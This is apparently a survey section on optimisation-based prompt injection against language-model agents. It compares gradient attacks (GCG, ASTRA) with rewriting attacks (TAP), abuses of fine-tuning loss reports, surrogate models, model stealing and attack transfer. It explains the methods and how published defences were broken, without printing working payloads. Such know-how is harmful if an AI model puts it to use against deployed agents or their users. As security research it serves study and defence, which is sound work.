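VeriGrey and IterInject improve an injection by having a language model rewrite it after each failure. An attacker who has the target's weights can also use them to search numerically for the tokens most likely to produce the unwanted output. In the most direct comparison so far, rewriting by a language model succeeded almost twice as often as the best-known method that uses the weights, even though having the weights ought to be a large advantage.

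### Injection as an optimisation problem

In the earlier notation for an agent's input, the attacker looks for the text x_adv that makes the wanted output y* most likely:

x_adv* = argmax P_θ(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv))

Argmax means the choice that gives the largest value. A model produces one token at a time, so the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Programs usually minimise the negative logarithm of that product, called the loss:

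L(x_adv) = −Σ_j log P_θ(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1})

Here x is the whole input and y_j is the j-th token of the target output. If that output has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, its probability is 0.05 and its loss is about 3. Raising the second probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to about 1.4.

For a task-universal injection, the attacker maximises the sum over k sample cases:

x_adv* = argmax Σ_i P_θ(y*_i | C(x_fixed,i, x_adv)), for i = 1 to k

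The attacker also has to choose the target y*. Hofer and colleagues did better by targeting a sentence in which the agent agrees to do the task than by targeting the exact tool call. In a small test, this raised the attack success rate from about 5% to about 13%. They point out that a tool call takes many tokens and that a small syntax error breaks it. The formula therefore optimises a proxy for the attacker's goal, and an agent may say it will send the email and then get the address wrong.

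*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) gives about 100,000 tokens as a typical vocabulary size. An attacker choosing 25 tokens from a vocabulary that size has 100,000^25, or 10^125, possible strings to search, and no computer can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Why gradients are a poor guide to words

A gradient helps by ranking the possible changes. A program can represent a token as a list of 100,000 numbers, all zero except for a single 1 that marks which token it is. The gradient g gives the slope of the loss along each of those numbers. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b at position i is then

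ΔL ≈ g_{i,b} − g_{i,a}

For a string of 20 tokens, one calculation ranks about two million possible replacements.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, however, and replacing a token is never a small change. An email cannot contain a word that is 99% "invoice" and 1% "tulip", so the attacker has to replace the whole word, and an estimate made at "invoice" may not predict the effect of "tulip".

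Images don't have this problem, because an attacker can change every pixel very slightly. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple gradient methods, which needed little compute, broke the defences of image classifiers far more reliably than any human could. Researchers then applied the same approach to language models, where small changes in wording can change the output greatly and unpredictably.

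Pandya and colleagues tested how much the gradient contributes by running the same search with and without it. On average, the loss fell at almost the same rate in both.

### GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the best-known attack of this kind. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for jailbreaking, and others later adapted it to prompt injection. It starts from an arbitrary string of tokens and repeats two steps:

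1. It uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist of strings, each of which differs from the current one by a single token.
2. It computes the actual loss of every string on the shortlist and keeps the best one.

The method is "greedy" because it always takes the best immediate improvement, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. The program uses the gradient only to propose candidates, then chooses between them by running the model to get the true loss.

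Nasr and colleagues report that the original method takes 500 steps with 512 evaluations each, or 256,000 evaluations, for a string of only 20 tokens. An evaluation takes less computation than a full run of an agent because the model does not have to write an answer or call any tools. On a private copy of the model, the attacker pays only for computing time.

In an injection, the optimised tokens, which look like gibberish, usually surround a plain statement of the attacker's request.

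### GCG and TAP on the same tasks

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs no weights. One language model writes several versions of an injection, and another scores the target agent's response to each from 1 to 10. The program drops the lowest-scoring versions, and the first model rewrites the rest using the scores, the agent's replies and any tool calls.

Hofer and colleagues compared the two methods on 80 cases from AgentDojo, pairing five user tasks with four attacker tasks in each of its four domains. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They ran each search four times and tested every resulting injection six times, because an agent may respond differently to the same text. The table includes a second set of TAP runs in which a weaker model wrote the injections.

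| Method | Needs weights | Success, one injection per task | Success, one injection for many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, with GPT-5 writing | No | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, with GPT-5-mini writing | No | 36.6% | 10.7% |

TAP was also faster. A search for a single task took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on a high-end graphics processor. For an injection meant to work on many tasks, TAP took 2.4 hours and GCG took 21.9.

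TAP's lead depends on the model that writes the injections. With GPT-5-mini in that role, TAP's injections succeeded less than half as often as GCG's on many tasks. The result therefore partly reflects GPT-5's skill at writing persuasive text, and attackers will presumably do better with the stronger models available now. GPT-5-mini also refused more often than GPT-5. About 47% of its searches ended in an empty injection or a refusal, which fell to about 23% after the researchers changed its instructions.

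TAP's advantage also varied by domain. It did best in the simulated Slack workplace, where its single-task injections worked about 67% of the time, but even a plain statement of the attacker's request worked there about a quarter of the time. In Workspace, where plain requests almost never worked, the many-task GCG injections did at least as well as TAP's.

Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimisation under a reasonable computing budget. They also argue that the meaning of an injection matters more than its exact tokens. Most of TAP's successful injections against Qwen3-4B used claims of authority or false statements that the user's task had ended. A language model can produce such a strategy in one attempt, whereas GCG would have to build it through token changes that each lower the loss.

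A separate test of the gradient replaced GCG's shortlist with random token changes and left everything else the same. On Qwen3-4B, in two of the four domains, the random version succeeded in about 33% of runs and standard GCG in about 25%. But the random version still computed the true loss of each candidate and kept the best one, which requires the weights or some other source of token probabilities. In the main tests, surrounding the attacker's request with random tokens, without any search, did much worse than TAP or GCG. The loss therefore seems to be the useful part of GCG, with the gradient adding little.

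This direct comparison rests on one small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers had no weights for GPT-5, and they could not run TAP on their other open model, Gemma3-4B, because no available software served it with a suitable template for tool calls. TAP could also improve with a better judge, since only about half of the attacks that its judge scored as successful had achieved the attacker's goal.

### The GPT-5 results

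GCG could attack GPT-5 only with injections optimised on the small open models, and these succeeded less than 1% of the time. TAP could query GPT-5 and succeeded 4.5% of the time with injections for single tasks and 4.7% with injections for many tasks.

Hofer and colleagues also report that the second kind of injection compromised 30% of the 80 task pairs across "four independent attempts". Those two figures cannot both describe four attempts. If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

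1 − (1 − 0.047)^4 ≈ 17.5%

Even if the chance of success differs between task pairs, four attempts could succeed on at most 4 × 4.7% = 18.8% of the pairs, and only if no two attempts succeeded on the same pair.

The test procedure probably explains why 4.7% of runs succeeded but 30% of pairs were compromised. Each pair had four searches, and each resulting injection was tested six times, which makes 24 runs per pair. A pair seems to count as compromised if any of those runs succeeded. If each run had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 68% of pairs would be compromised. The actual share is lower because the successes were concentrated in 24 pairs, where the injections worked in roughly 16% of runs. They never worked on the other 56.

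An attacker whose email the agent reads once should therefore expect a success rate of about 4.7%, and should expect about 30% only if they can try many times. Success also depended on the setting, and the injections for many tasks never worked on GPT-5 in AgentDojo's Travel domain, which the researchers had left out of the search.

GPT-5 tended to ignore text that claimed authority over it. The injections that worked resembled VeriGrey's context bridging. They presented the attacker's action as ordinary document content or as a step the user's task required. GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details, which stopped the attack because the attacker was not there to answer.

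### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They drew on four kinds of attack:

- gradient-based attacks, for which they used GCG
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding the ones that work
- search, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts and the program keeps the most promising and varied ones
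- human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that only change the prompt, but attacks found by search succeeded over 95% of the time.

The study is weaker evidence about gradients than its reputation suggests. The researchers picked the attacks they expected to work on each defence, so they did not test the four kinds on equal terms. They used gradients against only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised piece of text to the prompt to block jailbreaks. Against RPO, the gradient method GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The study ran no gradient attack on an injection benchmark, although Hofer and colleagues describe it as finding gradients the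 least effective method for prompt injection. Its advice to prefer other methods is an expert judgement, although a well-informed one, since Carlini and Nasr had helped to invent GCG.

The attacks without gradients often had other inside information. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked. For several defences, including RPO and StruQ, its reward depended partly or entirely on the probability the target assigned to the attacker's desired output, which an ordinary customer may not be able to see. The search attack was closer to what an outsider could do. It used the agent's visible responses and a second model's assessment of them, because the researchers did not find token probabilities useful for it. It succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 80 test cases, with a median of 13 attempts. Against GPT-5 Mini, its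 success rate was 75%, with a median of 58 attempts.

One of the 12 tests measured what an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. The defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, MELON flags them as the result of an injection. Without any information about MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. With full knowledge of the paper and code, it reached 95%, because it found injections that behaved differently in the second run. This 19-point gain required no access to the weights. MELON is an unusually favourable case for the attacker, though, because it depends on the attacker not knowing about the dummy request.

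The human attackers did best. In each of 29 scenarios that both groups tried, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them within 800 attempts. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people might try one scenario and only one had to succeed. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them. The participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could see the user's task and watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. This feedback seems to have helped them more than knowledge of the model would have.

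Newer models vary a lot in how well they resist the search attack. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on 80 AgentDojo cases with up to 800 attempts each. It succeeded in 90.0% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% against GPT-5.5. The median successful attack cost $0.91 against Gemini and $1.44 against GPT-5.5. These medians exclude the cases where every attempt failed, which were nearly nine in ten for GPT-5.5.

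### Using the model's attention

Most of the evidence that weights help comes from models trained to resist injection. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to treat anything between certain special tokens as data and to ignore instructions there. A filter removes imitations of those tokens from outside text. Hand-written attacks almost never succeeded against either defence. GCG succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign.

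Pandya and colleagues had the same access to SecAlign's weights, but their method, ASTRA, instead searches for tokens that make the model concentrate its attention on the attacker's instruction. They reason that a model would follow a harmless-looking instruction if it were the only one in the input, so an attack can work by making the model ignore everything else.

A large model has thousands of attention heads, each of which computes its own pattern of attention, and only some of them matter for a given output. Researchers usually find those heads through a long series of experiments in which they switch heads off or alter them. ASTRA uses gradients to estimate which heads would most change the probability of the desired output if their attention shifted slightly. It then searches for tokens that shift those heads' attention. Gradients are more reliable in the first step because attention,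 unlike a token, can change by a small amount.

ASTRA succeeded 75% of the time against a Mistral model trained with SecAlign and 57% against a Llama 3 model trained the same way. The attacker could use slightly more tokens than in SecAlign's own evaluation and could place them on both sides of the instruction. GCG also began to break SecAlign with a larger budget, though less often than ASTRA, so part of ASTRA's gain came from the looser limits on the attacker.

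Pandya and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the complete input, including the user's request. They call this assumption "often unrealistic" but made it to test the strongest possible attacker. Their tests also used simple instruction-following tasks, so the success rates don't apply to an agent that has to make correct tool calls.

ASTRA has to read the attention values that a model's weights produce, so a leak of architecture code would not make the attack possible. The paper calls the attack "architecture-aware", but the general design of these networks is already public.

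Attackers can sometimes break SecAlign without the weights. *TopicAttack* (2025) describes an attacker who knows nothing about the target system except the document in which the injection will appear. A language model writes a fake conversation that starts from the document's subject and gradually moves to the attacker's request. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against SecAlign versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but its success rate stayed below 1% against the SecAlign version of Llama 3 8B.

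That failure contrasts with ASTRA's 57% on a Llama 3 model with the same defence. The two papers used different tasks, so the gap isn't an exact measure of what the weights add. But it is the clearest sign in these studies that an attacker with the weights can break a model that resists a strong attack made without them.

The two attacks also seem to work similarly. *TopicAttack* examined the models' internal activity and found that injections succeeded more often when the attacker's instruction drew more attention relative to the user's. ASTRA shifts attention this way directly, and a gradual change of subject can do it with ordinary sentences.

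### Gemini's fine-tuning service

A service that the developer sells can sometimes give an attacker part of the information that the weights would provide. Google let customers fine-tune its Gemini models on their own examples and reported the training loss, which measures how far the model's answer was from the example's answer. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) realised that the loss could guide a search for injections.

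In this method, each training example pairs an input containing a candidate injection with the output that the attacker wants. The attacker sets the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the model, so low that the model barely changes. The loss that Google reports then approximates L for the original model. With many such examples, the attacker can compare candidate injections and keep the best, as GCG does in its second step, without seeing any weights or gradients.

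The reported loss was noisy, and Google returned the values in shuffled order. The researchers partly worked out how Google calculated the loss and designed their training examples so they could roughly recover the order.

Their injections succeeded 65% to 82% of the time against the Gemini models they tested on PurpleLlama, a public set of injection tests. They counted an attack as a success only if the model produced the attacker's output and nothing else, because Gemini sometimes told the user that a hidden comment was trying to change its answer. As far as they knew, these were the first optimised prompt injections against Gemini.

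The researchers told Google about the attack on 18 November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. It ruled out very low learning rates and required customers to submit examples in batches of at least four. Google said attackers could "no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs". Both restrictions take some control away from honest customers, who use the same settings and loss reports to train better models. Labunets and colleagues argue that this conflict between security and usefulness is hard to avoid. They also note that Google could not have told their fine-tuning jobs apart from ordinary ones.

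This attack required no leak, which counts against the idea that closed weights prevent optimisation. It also shows how useful the loss alone is to an attacker. Google, however, could restrict the service once it learned of the problem. A developer whose weights have leaked cannot restrict the attacker's copy, which gives the exact loss, in the right order, for as many candidates as the attacker has the resources to test.

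### White-box tests of SecPO

Chen and colleagues tested SecPO, a recent training method for resisting injection, both with and without access to the weights. It improves on SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had broken in 96% of cases. Meta-SecAlign's training penalises a model for straying too far from the original, undefended model's responses to injected inputs, and those responses are often insecure. SecPO instead compares the new model's responses with the original's responses to the same inputs without the injection. The researchers also trained the model on strong injections, which another language model rewrote up to 240 times per example.

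The table shows how often five attacks worked against Llama 3.1 8B after this training.

| Attack | Needs weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, up to 800 attempts | No | 12.3% |
| TAP, up to 800 attempts | No | 12.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, 10 attempts | No | 7.0% |
| GCG | Yes | 5.8% |
| Attack on the role markers | Partly (embeddings) | 10.6% |

GCG's rate had been 8.7% with the same strong injections and the older training objective. The rate for the role-marker attack, which uses the model's embeddings, rose only slightly, from 9.7% to 10.6%.

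Both attacks that use weights succeeded less often than genetic search and TAP, which don't need them, although the number of attempts and perhaps the test cases differed. The model could still be vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights. GCG had also failed against SecAlign, but Pandya and colleagues then used the same weights to attack the model's attention and succeeded most of the time. The white-box tests of SecPO did not include ASTRA or any other attack on attention.

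Chen and colleagues report the white-box results only as an extra, as they did not set out to stop attackers who have the weights. They argue that gradient-based attacks produce unreadable text, which a filter can catch by using a language model to measure how improbable the text is. Such a filter would probably stop most GCG strings, but an attacker with the weights can search for readable injections instead. This matters in practice for SecPO because the researchers have released the trained model, so anyone who uses it in a product will face attackers who can download the same weights.

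Chen and colleagues also considered defending the model by training it on gradient-based injections, but even the fastest methods take about a minute of processor time per example. They tried a shortcut that adjusts the model's embeddings directly, which allows small changes instead of whole-token swaps. It ran faster, but training on the results did not work well.

### Weak gradients and useful weights

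GCG and TAP are different attack methods, so comparing them doesn't measure how much having the weights helps an attacker. An attacker with stolen weights can run TAP on the stolen copy, then try GCG or ASTRA if TAP fails, so having the weights can't make the best available attack worse.

The test with random token changes is similarly limited because it removed the gradient but kept the loss. It shows only that gradients added little to one search on one small model. None of these studies measures the value of the weights, which would require giving two attackers the same target, goals and computing budget, letting only one use the weights, and allowing each to choose the best method available.

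Gradient methods may also improve. ASTRA beat GCG by changing the search objective, and someone with the weights can keep trying new objectives based on the network's internals, which gives them more options than an outsider who sees only text.

The weights are probably more useful to an attacker when the target resists ordinary attacks well. A typical successful search against Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than a dollar, so an attacker has little reason to steal its weights. GPT-5.5 withstood 800 attempts in most cases, and continuing to search through a paid account would cost more and give OpenAI more chances to notice. With a private copy, the attacker could make hundreds of thousands of attempts unobserved and use the loss and attention values to guide the search. Only OpenAI can currently measure how much further such a search would get, because nobody else has the weights.

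## Surrogate models and whether attacks on them transfer

An attacker who lacks GPT-5.5's weights can still search privately, for as long as they like, for injections that work on another model, then try them on GPT-5.5 in the hope that they transfer. Injections that Hofer and colleagues developed on small open models almost never worked on GPT-5. Other researchers have had more success, and the results depend heavily on which model they searched on and what kind of text they produced.

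### Surrogates and attack generators

People use "adversarial model" to mean either a surrogate model or an attack generator. A surrogate model imitates the target, and the attacker runs attacks on the surrogate. An attack generator is a language model trained to write attacks, and it doesn't have to resemble the target.

Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as a surrogate, reading its internal activity to judge which injections looked promising. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model to write an injection when given a user's task and an attacker's goal. They rewarded it when a separate target model followed the injection.

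Leaked code might make a surrogate more faithful to the target, but it is of little use to a generator, which learns from whether its attacks succeed and so needs a target that responds.

Generators for jailbreaking have existed for some time. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AmpleGCG, which learned from strings that GCG had found and can quickly produce hundreds of new ones. But in the paper's comparison, AmpleGCG succeeded on 28% of test requests to Llama 2 7B, while GCG's own slow search succeeded on 54%.

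A model that generates prompt injections can also leak. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model of this kind, trained by self-play. According to Yin and colleagues, OpenAI has released neither the model nor the details of its training. Stolen weights for such a model would probably help an attacker more than most source code, because it is built to write injections.

### Three sources of a surrogate

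Stolen weights make the best surrogate because the attacker can test attacks on the target model itself. The attacker's copy may still differ from the deployed system if the attacker guesses the system prompt wrongly or the developer has since updated the model.

The cheapest surrogate is an existing open model. The attacker downloads a Qwen or Llama model and hopes that it shares the target's weaknesses. Sometimes the attacker can use an open model that is related to the target. For example, Land and Bartolo used a leaked model to infer that Mistral had built its "medium" model on Llama 2.

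The attacker can also send the target many prompts, record its answers, and train their own model to respond the same way. This method takes the most work, and it is older than language models.

### Copying a model through its answers

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, that a paying customer could copy simple models exactly. Take logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability p. The conversion is reversible:

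ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w · x + b

The customer chooses x and sees p, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues attacked hosted image classifiers by training substitutes for them. They had a classifier label a small set of images, trained a substitute on the labels, used the substitute to choose more informative images, and repeated the process. They then used the substitute's gradients to alter images until the substitute misclassified them. A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84% of the altered images, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89%. The substitute only needed to make mistakes similar to the target's, which is much easier than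 matching its weights.

A large language model has billions of weights and passes its input through many layers, so nobody can solve for it as Tramèr and colleagues solved for logistic regression. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model computes its logits in the last step by multiplying a short list of internal numbers h by a large matrix W:

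z = W h

If h has 2,000 entries, the logits can vary in only 2,000 independent directions, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects enough logit lists can count those directions to find the model's internal width, and can also recover W up to an unknown change of coordinates. The researchers extracted this layer from two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The recovered layer cannot serve as a surrogate because it cannot run without the rest of the model.

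Recent concern has moved from recovering models' weights to copying their behaviour. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs, is a standard technique. Developers use it openly on their own models, but using it on a competitor's is disputed. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are companies' claims about their rivals, but Anthropic's figures indicate how much copying it thinks happens.

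Anthropic's complaint was about capabilities, which a student model can acquire without the teacher's resistance to attack. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that distilled reasoning models may be less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. Such a student would be a poor stand-in for a well-defended teacher, because attacks would work on it too easily for the attacker to learn much about which ones the teacher would resist.

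### What leaked code adds to each route

| Source of the surrogate | What leaked code can add | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The architecture and inference code to run them; the template and tokenizer to form the right input | The weights |
| Existing open model | Hints about which open model is the closest relative; the target's own prompts and tools to put around it | A model with similar tendencies |
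| Model trained on the target's answers | The training recipe; tool definitions from which to write realistic queries; knowledge of any decoys in the answers | The answers, training data and computing power |

When the surrogate is an open model, leaked code mainly helps the attacker reproduce the target's setting. An attacker who has the target's harness can give the open model the same system prompt and tools, so the injection is at least tested within similar surrounding text. The chat template is harder to reuse, because the open model may perform badly with the target's markers. The attacker has to choose between using the target's format and having a surrogate that works properly.

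A leaked architecture does little to help an attacker build a surrogate, because two models with the same architecture can respond quite differently to an injection if only one was trained to resist injections. With a leaked training recipe and enough computing power, an attacker could train an open model similarly, but they would still have to guess at the data.

The anti-distillation code in the Claude Code leak is the clearest example of leaked source code that could help someone train a surrogate on the target's answers, because it might help them discard decoys. They would still have to collect every genuine answer from the live service.

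### Why an attack on one model works on another

One explanation for transfer is that models learn from similar data. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and similar instruction-following examples, and some train on the outputs of other companies' models. Their models may therefore come to rely on similar cues, such as the style of a user's message. This explanation fits Chang and colleagues' finding that borrowed chat templates worked better the more they resembled the target's own.

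Another is shared representations, meaning that different networks come to organise meanings in similar ways inside. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, build a jailbreak on this idea. Where GCG aims at one particular sentence, their attack aims in principle at every response with the same meaning:

x* = argmax Σ_y P(y | request, x), summed over all responses y that comply

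They also require the prompt to stay predictable to a language model, which rules out gibberish. They argue that a gibberish string exploits quirks of one network, whereas a coherent sentence works through meanings that other networks also represent.

The simplest explanation for why attacks transfer is that some wording works on many models. Models are trained on text by people, who respond to authority, deadlines and plausible excuses. An attacker can falsely claim that a task is urgent without knowing anything about a model's internal activity.

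The three explanations overlap, since the same excuse might work on several models because they learned from the same text, but they lead to different predictions about leaks. If an attack works mainly through persuasive wording, an attacker can develop it without a surrogate that closely resembles the target, and leaked architecture adds almost nothing. If the attack depends on finer details of how a network processes text, a closer surrogate should help a lot. GCG's results favour the first possibility, because its strings are the most closely fitted to one network and transfer worst.

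### Attacks developed on small open models

Three studies developed attacks on an open model and tried them on closed ones. Li and colleagues tested direct prompt injections, and Lin and colleagues tested jailbreaks with a method called AGR. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the jailbreak just described. Their surrogate was Vicuna 7B, an older open model with weak safety training.

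| Study | Type of attack | Surrogate → target | Success on target | Comparison on the same target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Direct injection | Qwen2.5-7B → GPT-4o-mini | 23.2% | Starting text before optimisation: 23.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | Jailbreak | Qwen3-8B → o4-mini | 64.0% | GCG: 2.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | Jailbreak | Qwen3-8B → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% | GCG: 2.7% |
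| Lian and colleagues | Jailbreak | Vicuna 7B → GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | Plain request: 16.3% |
| Lian and colleagues | Jailbreak | Vicuna 7B → GPT-5 | 18.7% | Plain request: 0.0% |

#### Activation-guided injections

Li and colleagues began with injections that people had written for an online game. They ran thousands of combinations on Qwen2.5-7B, recorded its internal activity, and trained a small classifier to tell the successes from the failures. Their program then tries to improve an injection without ever querying the final target. It uses a language model to replace one random word at a time with another that plausibly fits there, and usually keeps the change if the classifier rates the new version as more like a success.

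The optimised injections worked 71.6% of the time on the surrogate and 23.2% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 58.7% and 0.7% for GCG's. Most of the success that transferred came from the human-written injections the search started from, which also worked 23.2% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Optimisation raised the success rate by 13.6 points on the surrogate and 7.4 points on Llama 3 8B, but the rate on Llama 3.1 8B went from 44.4% to 44.0%. On these five tasks, optimisation gained nothing on GPT-4o-mini, the one closed model.

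On two tasks not used to train the classifier, the optimised injections succeeded 33.8% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 20.0% for the starting text and 31.7% for prompts written by human experts. Even on these tasks, the surrogate gave only a small advantage over the experts' prompts. With Llama 3.1 as the surrogate, the optimised text succeeded 36.8% of the time on Llama 3.1 itself, less often than the unoptimised text.

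The paper's 49.6% average includes the surrogate. Without it, the average is 44.1%. The tasks were also simple, such as revealing a secret word or adding a sentence to an email draft, and none required a tool call.

#### AGR

Lin and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They noticed that successful jailbreaks drew relatively little attention to harmful words in the request and relatively more to harmful words in the model's reasoning. AGR trains a small program to choose among 17 ways of rewriting a request, such as shortening it or adding an emotional appeal, and another language model does the rewriting. The program's reward increases as the attention pattern moves closer to that of past successful jailbreaks. Measuring attention requires the surrogate's weights.

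Lin and colleagues then sent the prompts that worked on Qwen3-8B, unchanged, to the two closed models. GCG scored poorly partly because it often failed on the surrogate, but AGR still has a very large lead when only the prompts that worked there are counted. The paper does not state how many requests were tested, but all the rates in this comparison match whole numbers out of 150. If 150 were tested, AGR succeeded on 144 requests on Qwen3-8B and 96 on o4-mini, so about two-thirds of its successes transferred. GCG succeeded on only 32 on Qwen3-8B, and 3 of those transferred, or about 9%.

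It is less clear how much of the lead comes from reading attention. When the researchers replaced the attention reward with a score from GPT-4, which doesn't require access to the target model's weights, success on Qwen3-8B fell only from 96% to 88%. They did not repeat that test on the closed models. An older jailbreak method, AutoRAN, also reached 50.0% success on o4-mini by exploiting the reasoning of weaker models. Most of the transfer may come from persuasive, readable text, and the attention signal may make that text quicker to find.

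#### The semantic attack on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

The attack's 46.7% success rate on GPT-4.1, shown in the table, is about 30 points above the 16.3% for a plain harmful request. It is also close to the 43.3% reached by TAP, which queries the target and uses no surrogate. TAP has to send its failed drafts to the provider, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice would value getting similar results with a private surrogate. A version of GCG intended for transfer reached 31.3%, far above GCG's scores in the AGR tests, so token-level attacks can sometimes transfer too.

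GPT-5 was much harder to attack. Every earlier method scored zero, and the basic version of the semantic attack scored 1.7%. The improved version reached 18.7%, largely because it extended the prompt by several tokens at a time. When Lian and colleagues limited it to one token at a time, its score fell back to 1.7%.

The paper attributes the remaining failures partly to a content filter outside the model and says that GPT-5 had often begun to comply when the filter was triggered. The refusal message it reproduces says that the prompt triggered the filter, but doesn't show what GPT-5 had started to write. The paper also presents a mathematical guarantee of transfer between models, though a success rate below one in five suggests that the guarantee's assumptions do not hold for GPT-5 as customers receive it.

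#### What jailbreaks can and can't tell us about injection

Most of these figures come from jailbreaks, which don't have to produce a correct tool call. An injection can fail to transfer even if its pretext works on both models, because they may call different tools.

The content filter in the GPT-5 test would probably ignore a request to forward an invoice, so the 18.7% could understate the danger of injection as easily as overstate it. The comparison between methods carries over best to injection. Readable text transferred to another model far better than gibberish did, and the same is likely true of injections.

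### The barrier between weak and strong models

A public competition provides better evidence on injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. To win a scenario, a participant usually had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and conceal it from the user in its reply. About 3% of roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded.

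Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew the exact action they had to cause. They did not know which model they faced, because the site gave each model a random name. So they knew more about the task, and less about the target, than they would have learned from a leaked harness.

The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. In the other direction, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on all the other models, although there were only 44 of these attacks.

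The replayed attacks succeeded more often against models that resist injection poorly, whether those models were open or closed. Of all the replayed attacks, 51% succeeded against Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier, about the same as the 53% that succeeded against the open Qwen3 VL. Among other closed models, the rate was 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% for Opus 4.5. The open models happened to be among the weaker ones in this group.

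Attacks transfer better from strong models to weak ones than the reverse, because most attacks that beat a weak model are crude instructions that a strong model doesn't follow. An attack that beats a strong model has already passed a harder test. The contest may exaggerate transfer somewhat, because participants could adapt an idea that worked on one model for the next.

This makes small open models less useful as surrogates, and it reduces the value of leaked weights unless they come from a strong model. The best practice target for attacking one well-defended model may be another well-defended model, which anyone can reach through a paid account. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar direction of transfer for jailbreaks among open models. The largest open model it tested resisted attacks developed on the others, so it recommends larger models as surrogates. Its attacks from an open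 surrogate still transferred to closed frontier models.

Dziemian and colleagues relied on this barrier to transfer when deciding what to publish. They released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model, and shared the more dangerous attacks only with developers and the two governments' institutes. Because the 95 were selected for failing to transfer, they are weak evidence of how rarely Qwen attacks transfer.

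Some attacks transferred between model families. One group of 63 nearly identical injections, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This supports the idea that some wording works on many models. The contest has since become a series, with rounds up to August 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the models in this transfer test are a generation or more old.

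*APort Vault* (2026) found less transfer in a narrower setting. It tested 14 models by replaying attacks on agents that authorise payments. In the multi-turn tests at its middle difficulty levels, only 73 of 2,809 attacks caused a forbidden payment on any model. Of those, 33 worked on only one model, 28 worked on two, and none worked on more than five. These counts imply that an attack that works on one model has about a 9% chance of working on another chosen at random.

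At the highest level, the agent's own prompt contained an instruction to comply, and 13 attacks succeeded against 13 of the 14 models. The weakness was in the prompt, so it affected nearly every model given that prompt. An attacker who found such an instruction in leaked code would have much less need for a faithful surrogate.

### Generators that learn a transferable skill

The competition tested whether a fixed piece of text works on another model. A generator can write new text for each case, so its ability to write injections transfers, rather than any particular text.

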